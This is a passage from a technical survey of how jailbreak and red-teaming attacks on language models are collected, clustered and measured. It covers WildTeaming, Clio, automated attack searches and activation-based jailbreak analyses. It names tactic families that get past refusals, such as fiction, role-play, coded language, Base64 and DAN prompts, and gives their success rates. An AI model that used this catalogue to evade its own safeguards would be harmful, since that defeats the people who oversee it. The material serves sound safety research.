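| TAP attacks | 398 | 149 | 0.37 | 134 |
| PAP attacks | 398 | 118 | 0.30 | 134 |
| Anthropic sample | 500 | 66 | 0.13 | 169 |
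| Safety-Tuned Llamas | 500 | 66 | 0.13 | 169 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 84 | 0.17 | 169 |

The claim of greater diversity holds in comparisons with TrustLLM, PAP and all three sets of safety-training data. At equal size, the logs would have at least two and a half times as many clusters as the Anthropic sample. This is unsurprising because the researchers had filtered the logs to find disguised requests, but it supports their point that public safety-training data contained few of the tactics people actually use.

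The totals don't show whether the chat logs are more varied than PAIR, TAP or the DAN set. A sample of the logs the size of the DAN set would contain the most clusters if all clusters outside the published lists were equally large. That maximum is about 900 clusters using the shares in the main list and about 2,400 using those in the pie chart. The true figure is between 225 and one of these maximums, and the DAN set's 510 falls within both ranges. Anyone with the cluster assignments could calculate the exact figure in minutes.

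The average number of tactics per prompt doesn't depend on sample size in this way, so it is a fairer comparison. The logs average 6.26 tactics per prompt, well above PAIR (4.64), TAP (4.68) and PAP (3.93) but slightly below the DAN set (6.57). By this measure, the DAN prompts, which people chose to share, are about as elaborate as those in the filtered logs.

### How much the two logs overlap

The researchers also counted clusters in each log separately, finding 2,526 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat. These add up to 6,429, which is 741 more than the combined total of 5,688. If both counts draw on the same set of 5,688 clusters, 741 clusters appear in both logs and the other 87% appear in only one.

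The clusters from the two logs may not combine exactly like sets, because pooling the logs can join two clusters that were separate within one log. That lowers the total even if the logs have no tactic in common. The overlap is still low enough to suggest that a third log would add many more clusters. The preprint of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* acknowledges that the two logs limit the tactics the researchers could find and may not reflect everything that real users try.

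A standard method from ecology gives a rough estimate of how many more clusters there might be. WildChat contains 741 of the 2,526 LMSYS clusters, or 29%. If the logs were independent samples from one pool of tactics, WildChat's 3,903 clusters would also be about 29% of the pool, for a total of about 13,300. This method tends to underestimate the total because common tactics are more likely to appear in both logs.

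People probably don't have 13,300 different techniques for getting round a refusal, but there could easily be that many descriptions of the techniques they use.

### Techniques or wordings

The procedure makes duplicate descriptions likely. GPT-4 worked on one prompt at a time with a list of known tactics, so it could define the same new tactic in different words for different prompts. Two such definitions could end up in separate clusters if the similarity of their embeddings fell below the threshold.

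The names in the pie chart suggest that this happened often. "Fictional justifications" and the creation of an alternate universe without real-world constraints are separate clusters. Non-ethical characters, sexual characters and detailed personas each have their own cluster too. Two more cover coded language, one for explicit content and one for symbols. An analyst could reasonably reduce these seven clusters to three techniques: fiction, role-play and coded language.

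Some clusters mix tactics that should be separate. The published examples for "roleplay as a rule-breaking entity" include threatening the model's existence, which isn't role-play. The cluster for assigning several identities to the model includes a definition about giving it a detailed persona, although detailed personas have their own cluster in the pie chart.

A better test is to count clusters in attacks already known to be alike. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of attack methods included AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from human-written ones. They described it as producing just one type of attack, and its successful attacks on one model had an average similarity of 0.97. Their tactic count was still 36, higher than the 27 for PAIR, whose attacks were much less alike. That is a lot for nearly the same text, even though a long jailbreak can combine many tactics.

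The DAN set suggests the same thing. Many of its jailbreaks are adapted copies of one another, and grouping them by edit distance gave 74 groups, while WildTeaming's procedure gave 510 clusters. Some of the difference is expected, because a prompt belongs to only one edit-distance group but can contribute several tactics, though copies of a text should mostly contribute the same tactics.

The figure of 5,688 is best understood as the number of groups of descriptions that remained separate when embedded with Nomic Embed and clustered at a threshold of 0.75. The count of 9 tactic families in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* likewise depends on the minimum cluster size used there, but the paper describes its results as similar in kind to WildTeaming's.

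Near-duplicates did little harm to WildTeaming's main purpose, combining tactics into new attacks. They would be a serious problem for someone who reported 5,688 as the number of known ways to jailbreak a model. A simple check would be to ask reviewers whether pairs of definitions from neighbouring clusters describe the same technique.

### Clio: summarising before clustering

Anthropic uses a related method to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The system embeds these answers and groups them with k-means. Another model then names each cluster from a sample of its answers and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few broad categories down to thousands of narrow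 ones.

The question asked about each conversation determines how the conversations are grouped. Asking for the overall topic groups conversations about the same subject. Tamkin and colleagues mention that one could also ask about the user's prompting style, and an analyst with an attack corpus could ask how the user tried to get past a refusal. Clio can extract answers to several questions from a conversation, but each clustering uses only one of them. In WildTeaming, a single prompt can instead contribute six or seven separate tactics to the same clustering.

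Clio's developers also treat the number of clusters differently, setting it in advance according to the size of the dataset. They regard conversations as a continuous spread without clear gaps, and think k-means works well because it marks out neighbourhoods in that spread. The number of clusters is then a choice about how much detail to show. It would be sensible to treat WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters the same way.

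The developers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with this method would cost $48.81 using 2024 models and prices, nearly all of it for writing the summaries.

### How accurate Clio was

The developers checked the stages by hand. Reviewers judged the summaries accurate for 96% of 200 conversations, half of which had triggered Anthropic's safety tools. Most often, the faulty summaries left out some of the requests in a long conversation, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. In a review of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong. Titles were accurate for 99% of the ordinary clusters and 96% of those from flagged conversations, where the inaccurate titles were mostly too vague about the harm.

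They also tested Clio on 19,476 ordinary conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, divided into 18 categories. The developers think Claude's tendency to avoid discussing such material affected both the summaries and the test conversations, and some of the categories overlapped. A safety-trained model used to summarise attacks may therefore be least reliable on the worst ones.

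These tests measured how well Clio recovers topics, such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating. Claude wrote the conversations to fit these topics, so they were probably tidier than real ones. The 84% figure doesn't show how well Clio would separate role-play from coded language when both are used to make the same request.

### What Anthropic used it for

Clio helped Anthropic find abuse that was hard to see in single conversations. One large cluster contained requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. An edit-distance search would also catch a shared template like this, but Tamkin and colleagues report that several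 of the schemes they found varied the format enough to evade simple text matching.

Anthropic also ran Clio to look for misuse it hadn't anticipated, both after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer and before that year's US elections. Staff reviewed suspicious clusters before acting on any account.

A third use was to test Anthropic's own safety classifiers. For each cluster, the developers compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison looks for regions where a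 classifier fails, much as Kour and colleagues had done for a model. It relies on Claude's ratings, which matched human ratings well (a rank correlation of 0.84) in the sample of 200 conversations.

Clio is poorly suited to finding rare attacks, however serious, because it reports patterns across many conversations. In ordinary use, it also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster as an example. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations and can trace the results to individual accounts. A published map of attacks could still benefit from requiring several accounts per cluster, so that one prolific attacker could not form a cluster alone.

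## Attacks generated by automated search

People wrote most of the attacks in the collections described so far, but a program can also write and test attacks by the thousand. It usually uses three models: an attacker that writes prompts, a target that answers them, and a judge that decides whether each answer is harmful. Some programs search for unreadable strings of characters, but those described below produce ordinary language. Researchers use clustering to describe what a search found. They also use it to keep the search varied, because a program rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked.

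### Half a million questions for a chatbot

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, to write 500,000 questions that might start a conversation, and tested them on a chatbot built from the same model. A smaller classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, which left 18,444 questions to examine.

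To embed a question, the researchers averaged the vectors of its words from FastText, an older set of word embeddings. They then used k-means to form 100 clusters, averaging about 184 questions each. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "Did the librarian insult the customer?" and "Did the customer insult the librarian?" get the same embedding. Questions that share stock phrases also end up close together.

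Perez and colleagues present three of the clusters. One contains questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or faced no consequences, and the chatbot tended to go along with the dubious premise. The other two contain questions about embarrassing or memorable moments and about favourite things, and the chatbot gave vulgar answers to them. The researchers suggested giving the chatbot more examples of a speaker rejecting a premise or declining to answer. We can learn little about technique from these clusters because the questions are almost undisguised.

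Perez and colleagues clustered only the questions that had drawn offensive replies, as in the filter-and-cluster method that Kour and colleagues later tested. A large cluster may therefore reflect what the attacker tried most often rather than what worked best, as on the map of the 2025 agent competition. Perez and colleagues recommended examining small clusters as well as large ones, because an attacker model's biases can make some kinds of question rare.

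### Clustering to choose a sample

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) clustered a model's outputs before searching for attacks. They wanted to label a varied sample of those outputs to train a judge suited to that model. They embedded 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a small older model, using its last-layer activations at each sentence's final token. They then ran k-means and sampled equally from every cluster.

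If 9,000 of 10,000 outputs fall in one cluster and the rest are spread over nine others, a random sample of 100 would contain about 90 outputs from the large cluster, while drawing 100 equally from the clusters would take ten from each. Equal sampling doesn't require anyone to name the clusters, and a badly placed cluster boundary does little harm.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for prompts that would make an early GPT-3 model make false statements. They had no access to its activations, so they used a separate text encoder. People labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true by common knowledge (60%), false by common knowledge (22%) or neither (18%). Because the researchers had filtered the statements and sampled them evenly across clusters, these percentages don't show how often the model normally made false statements.

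### Searches that narrow

Perez and colleagues also trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

Casper and colleagues knew from earlier work that these searches can collapse into repetitive prompts, so they also rewarded cosine distance between the embeddings of prompts in the same batch. To test the effect of this reward, they repeated the searches without it. In the search against GPT-3, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. The search against GPT-2-xl produced prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which worked. The distance reward prevented the worst of this collapse, although some repetition remained.

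According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), pursuing diversity in embeddings doesn't necessarily produce a variety of attack styles or risk categories. In the bookshop example, a program could earn the reward for distance by asking the librarian character for the endings of a hundred different novels, using the same role-play technique every time.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing while keeping the topic fixed. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, before training and after each update. Tava compared the spread of the attacks using the ratio

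$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

where $d_b$ is the mean cosine distance between pairs of attacks written for request $b$. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. After 24 updates rewarded only for success, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the success rate of first attempts rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

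Some of that loss reflects length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks were already closer together before it. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the ratios were 0.68 to 0.72. Removing near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) would have missed most of the narrowing, because they made up only 13% to 21% of the total at the end.

Tava also assigned each successful attack to whichever of seven technique descriptions was nearest in embedding space. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, rose from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late. The extent of narrowing varied between runs, with hypothetical framing making up 79%, 63% and 32% of successes at the last update. These labels come from the same embedding model as the diversity measure, so they don't independently confirm the narrowing. The judge's preferences may also have contributed to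 the shift.

Narrow searches can mislead developers about a model's weaknesses. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison in which a search that exploited earlier successes succeeded more often than one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). In another study it cites, researchers expanded a model's safety training with machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

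### Recombining known tactics

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* describes a program that searches for combinations of the 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics in WildTeaming's collection. In each round, a small neural network uses embeddings to score 500 random combinations, and an attacker model turns the chosen combination into a prompt. The verdict of a single safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then updates the network.

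The researchers compared random selection with an exploratory setting and an aggressive one that favoured combinations resembling past successes. Each method made 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

| | Random | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests used in them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Distinct tactics used in them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
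| Mean similarity between requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Clusters of requests | | 14 | 24 |

They clustered the successful requests and tactics separately with HDBSCAN. In the exploratory run, the largest of the 14 request clusters were mental health (23.6%), fraud and cybercrime (18.0%) and medical misinformation (14.5%). Among the nine tactic families, fictitious framing made up 30.8%, role-play 26.7%, obfuscation 22.3% and legitimisation, which gives the request an innocent justification, 9.3%. The other five together made up about 11%.

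The aggressive run's 24 request clusters covered narrower subjects and were more concentrated on medical and health themes. The run had more clusters even though its requests were more alike on average, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of variety.

The paper attributes the extra clusters to the larger number of successful attacks. This explanation works only if the researchers counted repeats of the same request, because the aggressive run succeeded with fewer distinct requests and used each about four times on average. If they did, a request that succeeded 15 times with different tactics would reach the minimum cluster size and could form a cluster by itself.

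### Clusters that return the search's ingredients

The researchers found that their request topics and tactic types reflected those WildTeaming had already reported. This was almost inevitable, because they clustered requests and tactics that the program had selected from WildTeaming's collection. The same result from independently collected data would be good evidence that the categories recur. They did not cluster the finished attacks, so any new technique the attacker model might have invented while writing them could not have appeared as a family.

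The clusters may still show which known areas worked best against this target. To judge that, we would need each area's share of the original collection. If mental health accounts for 22% of the original requests, a share of 23.6% among the successes is unremarkable, but if it accounts for 5%, the area is heavily overrepresented among the successes. Clustering the successes from the random run would give a similar baseline.

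The choice of judge also affects which attacks count as successes. Casper and colleagues ran their search for false statements with two different judges. With a judge trained on the 20,000 labelled statements, the search produced prompts about American politics. With one trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims, it produced toxic and violent text that mostly made no factual claim, but the judge still labelled 95% of the resulting outputs false. Clustering the successes from each search would suggest very different weaknesses in the same model.

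A similar effect could explain some of the health clusters in the Llama 3 results. One example request asks the model to say that exercise can replace therapy, and a judge that is strict about medical advice could make the model look very vulnerable to such requests. The researchers acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may have produced both false positives and false negatives.

They also tested the program on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, with a different judge. It succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama 3 70B, with up to 150 attempts at each. The program's choice of tactics therefore did more than exploit the first judge's mistakes. But HarmBench supplied the requests, so this test doesn't show whether the concentration on health was real.

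The embedding model also affects the search. The network used embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, reduced to ten dimensions with UMAP. When the researchers used BERT embeddings instead in a test on another target, the network learned more slowly and had a lower success rate. The embeddings therefore influenced which attacks entered the corpus before anyone clustered it. An analyst who clusters the corpus with the same encoder will tend to find the similarities that guided the search.

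### Simulated scams

The scam dialogues that Yuan and colleagues clustered with BERTopic are circular in another way. The dialogues lasted up to ten turns, and the researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to take part from the first turn.

They embedded the text with multilingual-e5-base, which handles both English and Chinese, but modelled the two languages separately. UMAP used 15 neighbours and reduced the embeddings to five dimensions, and HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size was 20 for English and 25 for Chinese. The main text describes clustering individual turns, but the appendix describes joining all of one speaker's turns in a dialogue into one document. The published tables assign one topic to each dialogue, which fits the appendix.

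Two researchers sorted the attacker topics into ten families and the victim topics into another ten. Their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa = 0.77).

| Attacker family | English dialogues | Chinese dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a private channel | 84% | 81% |
| Faking credentials | 84% | 78% |
| Creating urgency | 78% | 51% |
| Giving small favours | 56% | 45% |
| Disguising payments | 49% | 38% |
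| Collecting personal information | 45% | 49% |
| Exploiting earlier commitments | 40% | 37% |
| Threatening a loss | 32% | 24% |
| Building rapport | 20% | 17% |
| Invoking authority | 18% | 23% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100% because the researchers could assign a topic to several families, and every dialogue in that topic then counts towards each family. If a topic contains 500 dialogues and its typical dialogues create urgency, all 500 count as urgent, even if only 300 are. The large difference in urgency between English and Chinese could therefore depend on how the researchers classified a few large topics.

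Many of these strategies were also in the attacker's instructions, so finding them in the dialogues partly confirms that the models followed instructions. The published example prompt, for a scammer posing as customer service, includes instructions to claim access to order details, move the conversation to a private app, ask for verification codes and apply time pressure. The researchers also checked that the families matched persuasion strategies in existing literature, which made it harder for an unfamiliar strategy to become a family.

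The victim's instructions were looser. They banned real personal details but did not script a defence, so the victim families are better evidence of what the models did on their own. The victim resisted moving to another channel in 95% of Chinese dialogues and 71% of English ones. It showed readiness to end the conversation in none of the Chinese dialogues and 1.8% of the English ones.

### Checking for circularity

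In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis describe a program that writes prompt injections from a taxonomy of 132 sub-techniques, and they measure its coverage with the same taxonomy. On one benchmark, the program found successful attacks for more than 90% of the taxonomy's techniques, while no competing program exceeded 65%. This measure naturally favors a program that works through the taxonomy.

To reduce this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis label each successful attack from its text alone, ignoring the technique the program was supposed to use. They also compare programs at equal numbers of successes and add two measures that don't use the taxonomy. For these, they mask the goal of each attack, which removes much of the topic, and embed the remaining text. One measure is the mean cosine distance between attacks. The other is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different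 items:

$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between attacks, with every entry divided by the number of attacks. Four identical attacks score 1, and four with no similarity to one another score 4. Two pairs of identical attacks, with no similarity between the pairs, score 2. These measures don't use the taxonomy's categories, but they still depend on which attacks the embedding model places close together.

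### Whether searches find new kinds of attack

Perez and colleagues compared their results with a dataset of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. Of the 100 noun phrases in Gopher's questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in what the people had written. The human dataset also lacked 37 of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies. Some of this difference may come from sample size, since Gopher wrote half a million questions and the human dataset had only 2,598 opening questions. The new phrases also don't necessarily reflect new techniques.

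In another example, Casper and colleagues found political prompts, although none of the statements that people had labelled false mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. The search had moved well beyond its labelled examples to a new topic, and many of the resulting outputs were garbled.

AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that develops its own tactics by trial and error, comes closer to finding new techniques. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* reports that it found a few dozen novel tactics across many trials, far fewer than the thousands in WildTeaming's collection.

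Searches can also overlook techniques that people already know. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one known technique.

None of these comparisons shows that a search found a whole family of attacks unknown to people. Researchers could test this directly by clustering human-written and machine-written attacks together and having reviewers read any cluster that contains only machine-written ones. The two sources might separate because of writing style, as may have happened on STAR's map. To reduce that risk, researchers could first have one model summarise the technique in every attack, then cluster the summaries.

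## Whether clusters follow topic, wording or technique

Two attacks can share a topic, some wording or a technique. An embedding combines all three in one list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares two such lists with a single number. An analyst therefore can't tell from a high similarity which of the three the attacks have in common.

In a toy embedding with three axes, for drugs, hate and role-play, the relative weights of topic and technique determine which prompts are closest. Attack A is a role-play request for hateful text, B is a role-play request about drugs, and C is a plain request about drugs. If topic has a weight of 2 and technique a weight of 1, then A is (0, 2, 1), B is (2, 0, 1) and C is (2, 0, 0). By cosine similarity, the nearest neighbour of B is C, the other drugs request. If the technique weight rises above about 2.5, the nearest neighbour becomes A, the other role-play.

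Wording can outweigh both topic and technique. Suppose prompts A and C contain the same stock phrase, and a fourth axis gives that phrase a weight of 3. With the weight for technique back at 1, A and C are now the closest pair, although they share neither topic nor technique.

| Weights | A and B (same technique) | B and C (same topic) | A and C (same phrase, if any) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 2, technique 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0 |
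| Topic 2, technique 3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Topic 2, technique 1, phrase 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Nobody sets these weights directly. They emerge from the embedding model's training, and real embeddings have no labelled axes to read them from.

Clusters of ordinary documents don't always follow topic either. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders that people had sorted into 21 policy topics. When they ran k-means on embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the clusters matched the topics with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only 0.10, partly because texts from the same source stayed together. Removing the information about source from the embeddings raised the ARI to 0.21. All ten embedding models they tried improved.

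### Fourteen clusters of plain requests

Plain harmful requests should be the easiest attacks to cluster by topic, because they use almost no technique. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) embedded such requests with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and grouped them using k-means, with the number of clusters set to 14 to match their 14 categories of cyberattack. They concluded that the clusters validated the categories, giving as examples keylogging (secretly recording what someone types), password cracking and privilege escalation, each of which fell almost entirely within one cluster.

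The results cover 114,912 items, but these are copies of about 125 requests. The researchers combined each request with 912 sets of attack strategies, then clustered the plain request behind each combination, so every request appears 912 times. Password cracking and privilege escalation have only one request each, and k-means puts identical texts in the same cluster, so all 912 items in each category had to end up together. The privilege-escalation request shares its cluster with 27 malware requests and two others, and the password-cracking request is in a cluster of five requests from five categories. Keylogging is a real success because its five requests were all placed in the same cluster.

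Overall, the clusters match the categories only weakly. Malware makes up 57% of the items and appears in 13 of the 14 clusters. Purity, the share of items that belong to the most common category in their cluster, is 0.71 based on the published counts, but putting every item in a single cluster would give 0.57. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is about 0.22, or 0.20 if each request counts once.

The category labels are also unreliable. Six language models voted on them, and their overall agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.05), although it was much higher within most individual categories. Two experts then checked 300 prompts. Where the experts agreed, the models' label matched theirs 71% of the time overall but never for attacks using USB devices. Some of the mismatch between clusters and categories may therefore come from errors in the labels. The clusters do recover some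 topics, but not enough to validate a set of 14 categories.

Hossain and colleagues also used all-mpnet-base-v2 to measure how similar disguised attacks were to the plain requests behind them. For PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request, the mean similarity was between 0.64 and 0.81, depending on the model under attack. For requests encoded in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits, it was about 0.11. Within a single corpus, PAIR attacks would therefore probably cluster largely by topic, while Base64 attacks might cluster as encoded text regardless of topic.

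*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives another example of topic dominating. It describes a jailbreak detector that uses embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model. In role-play and DAN-character attacks, the words of the harmful request contributed more to the detector's score than the surrounding template did. This result may not carry over to clustering, because those words are especially useful for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, which clustering algorithms aren't designed to do.

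The dataset from *The Art of the Jailbreak* could be used to test whether a given encoder's clusters mainly follow topic or technique. It pairs every request with every set of strategies, so topic and technique vary independently. Someone could cluster the finished attacks and calculate two ARIs, one against the requests and one against the strategies. The higher ARI would show which of the two the clusters mainly follow.

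### Cue words

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, rely heavily on what they call triggering cues. Some are openly harmful words such as "steal", and others are phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker would have little reason to include.

When the 520 requests in AdvBench were embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, more than 45% had a near-copy at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems.

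Golchin and Wetter assume that the prompts in each group of duplicates share a single harmful aim. That is reasonable at a similarity threshold of 0.95 but less certain at 0.85, because many of these prompts begin with the same words, which raises their similarity even when they ask for different things. They chose this encoder partly to limit that effect.

The repetition makes cluster sizes misleading. When the researchers kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. At that rate, a cluster of 50 requests would contain about 20 distinct ones.

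Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests without the cues while keeping their aims. Averaged over ten models, the success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. They concluded that the cues cause most refusals. But the experiment doesn't isolate wording, because the rewriting also turned real situations into fictional ones, and fiction is itself a technique. In addition, the same model wrote the new versions and judged the answers to them.

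Cue words probably make clustering look more reliable than it is. A word like "steal" makes the topic easy for the encoder to detect. Requests with the same aim but without the word could land in another cluster or among harmless prompts, where most of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub were. If a model consistently refuses the prompts in a cluster, it may only be recognising their vocabulary.

### Isolating the technique

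An analyst who wants clusters of techniques can first use a model to describe the technique in each prompt and then cluster the descriptions, as WildTeaming did. The quality of the clusters is limited by how well the model extracts the techniques. Edit distance can't replace this step because it groups prompts by wording.

Another approach is to subtract the embedding of the plain request from that of the full prompt. In the toy example, a plain request for hateful text is (0, 2, 0), and subtracting it from A leaves (0, 0, 1). Subtracting C from B leaves the same vector, so A and B now have a similarity of 1 whatever weight the model gives to technique.

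Real embeddings don't add as exactly as the toy vectors do. Many models rescale their output to length 1, and doing the same to the toy vectors before the subtraction gives a similarity of 0.95 between the two differences.

Subtraction can even make clustering by technique worse when a disguise hides the topic. Suppose an encoded drugs request and an encoded hate request both have the embedding (0, 0, 1), so that a clustering by technique would correctly group them. Subtracting the embeddings of the plain requests, (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), gives (−2, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 1). These have a similarity of only 0.20, because the subtraction has put each topic back in with a minus sign. Base64 attacks have low similarity to their plain requests, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

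The method also needs a plain version of every request. Researchers already have one if they made the attacks by adding templates to known requests, but for chat logs a person or a model has to write it. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, subtracted text embeddings in this way to group past attacks so that an automated attack program could reuse them.

If the attacks have topic labels, an analyst can remove topic statistically instead. Fan and colleagues removed source and language with LEACE, a method that looks for the matrix $P$ that solves

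$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

where $X$ is the embedding and $C$ is the label to remove. The condition means that no linear classifier can use the new embeddings to predict the label better than by always guessing the same answer. The minimisation keeps the embeddings as close as possible to the originals. An analyst could use topic as the label, but this would cause trouble if topic and technique went together. If most of the hate attacks in a corpus used role-play, erasing hate would also erase some of the role-play.

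Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tried to remove an unwanted attribute from embeddings without having labels for it. One of their methods runs k-means and erases the information that separates the clusters, using cluster membership in place of the missing labels. On two collections of Swiss legal texts in three languages, this worked as well as using the true language labels. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, it left noticeably more information about the source than using the true labels did. They also found that nonlinear classifiers could sometimes recover an attribute that linear ones could barely detect. On an attack corpus, the k-means method could also erase the attack technique if the clusters follow it.

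### Groups in a model's activations

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied subtraction to the target model's activations, the internal vectors it computes as it processes a prompt. They combined 352 harmful requests with 25 types of jailbreak and tested four chat models from 2023 and early 2024. For each attack, they took the activations at the prompt's last token in a middle layer and subtracted those for the plain request. They then used principal component analysis to plot the differences for the most effective jailbreak types.

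The attacks formed clear groups by jailbreak type. In the two Vicuna models, similar types were also near one another, with separate areas for evil characters, fiction and rules about writing style. These broader groups were less clear in Qwen 14B and MPT 7B.

Some of this grouping may come from wording. Most of the types use a fixed template, so attacks of the same type share most of their text. But attacks made with GCG, a search method that adds a different string of unreadable characters to each request, also grouped together. This is the best evidence that wording doesn't explain all of the grouping, although the strings may be similar just because they are all unreadable. The researchers judged the groups from plots and didn't report a score for how well the groups separated.

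### Whether a shared cluster means a shared cause

If the attacks in a cluster all exploit one weakness, a single fix might stop them. Ball and colleagues found evidence of a weakness that extends well beyond one cluster. They averaged the activation differences for each jailbreak type to get a "jailbreak vector", and the vectors for different types all pointed in broadly similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

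Ball and colleagues then collected jailbreaks that had worked and ran them again, subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type from the model's activations as it processed the prompt and wrote its answer. This cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model, even though most of the jailbreaks were of other types. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the success rate between 57% and 71%. They concluded that the jailbreaks share a common component.

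One possible explanation is that jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful in the model's activations. One direction in the activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and in most of the models, successful jailbreaks scored much lower on it than the plain requests did. But the size of the drop didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. For example, an evil-character prompt worked on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B with a comparatively small drop.

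Kirch, Field and Casper concluded in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a 2024 workshop paper, that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt. They collected 10,800 attempts by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They repeated the subtraction on Gemma 7B and again found that attacks clustered by method. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an attack would succeed. On methods included in training, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%. When the researchers left one method out of training and tested the probes on it, mean accuracy fell to 64% and 59% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

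The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probes could score well on familiar methods just by identifying which method was used. One method succeeded on 83% of requests and another on 66%, while half of the methods succeeded on 4% or fewer. According to the published rates, a probe that detected only whether an attack used one of the nine most successful methods would predict the outcome correctly about 78% of the time. That shortcut can't separate successes from failures within a single unfamiliar method. A fairer comparison would also measure how well the probes separate them within each familiar method.

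In the published version, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) extended the test to five models. Accuracy on methods seen in training was at least 70% for every model and above 80% for three of them. The table gives mean accuracy for three kinds of probe on methods left out of training.

| Model | Linear | Transformer | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
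| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Ministral, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety training, is the clear exception. Every kind of probe transferred much better on that model.

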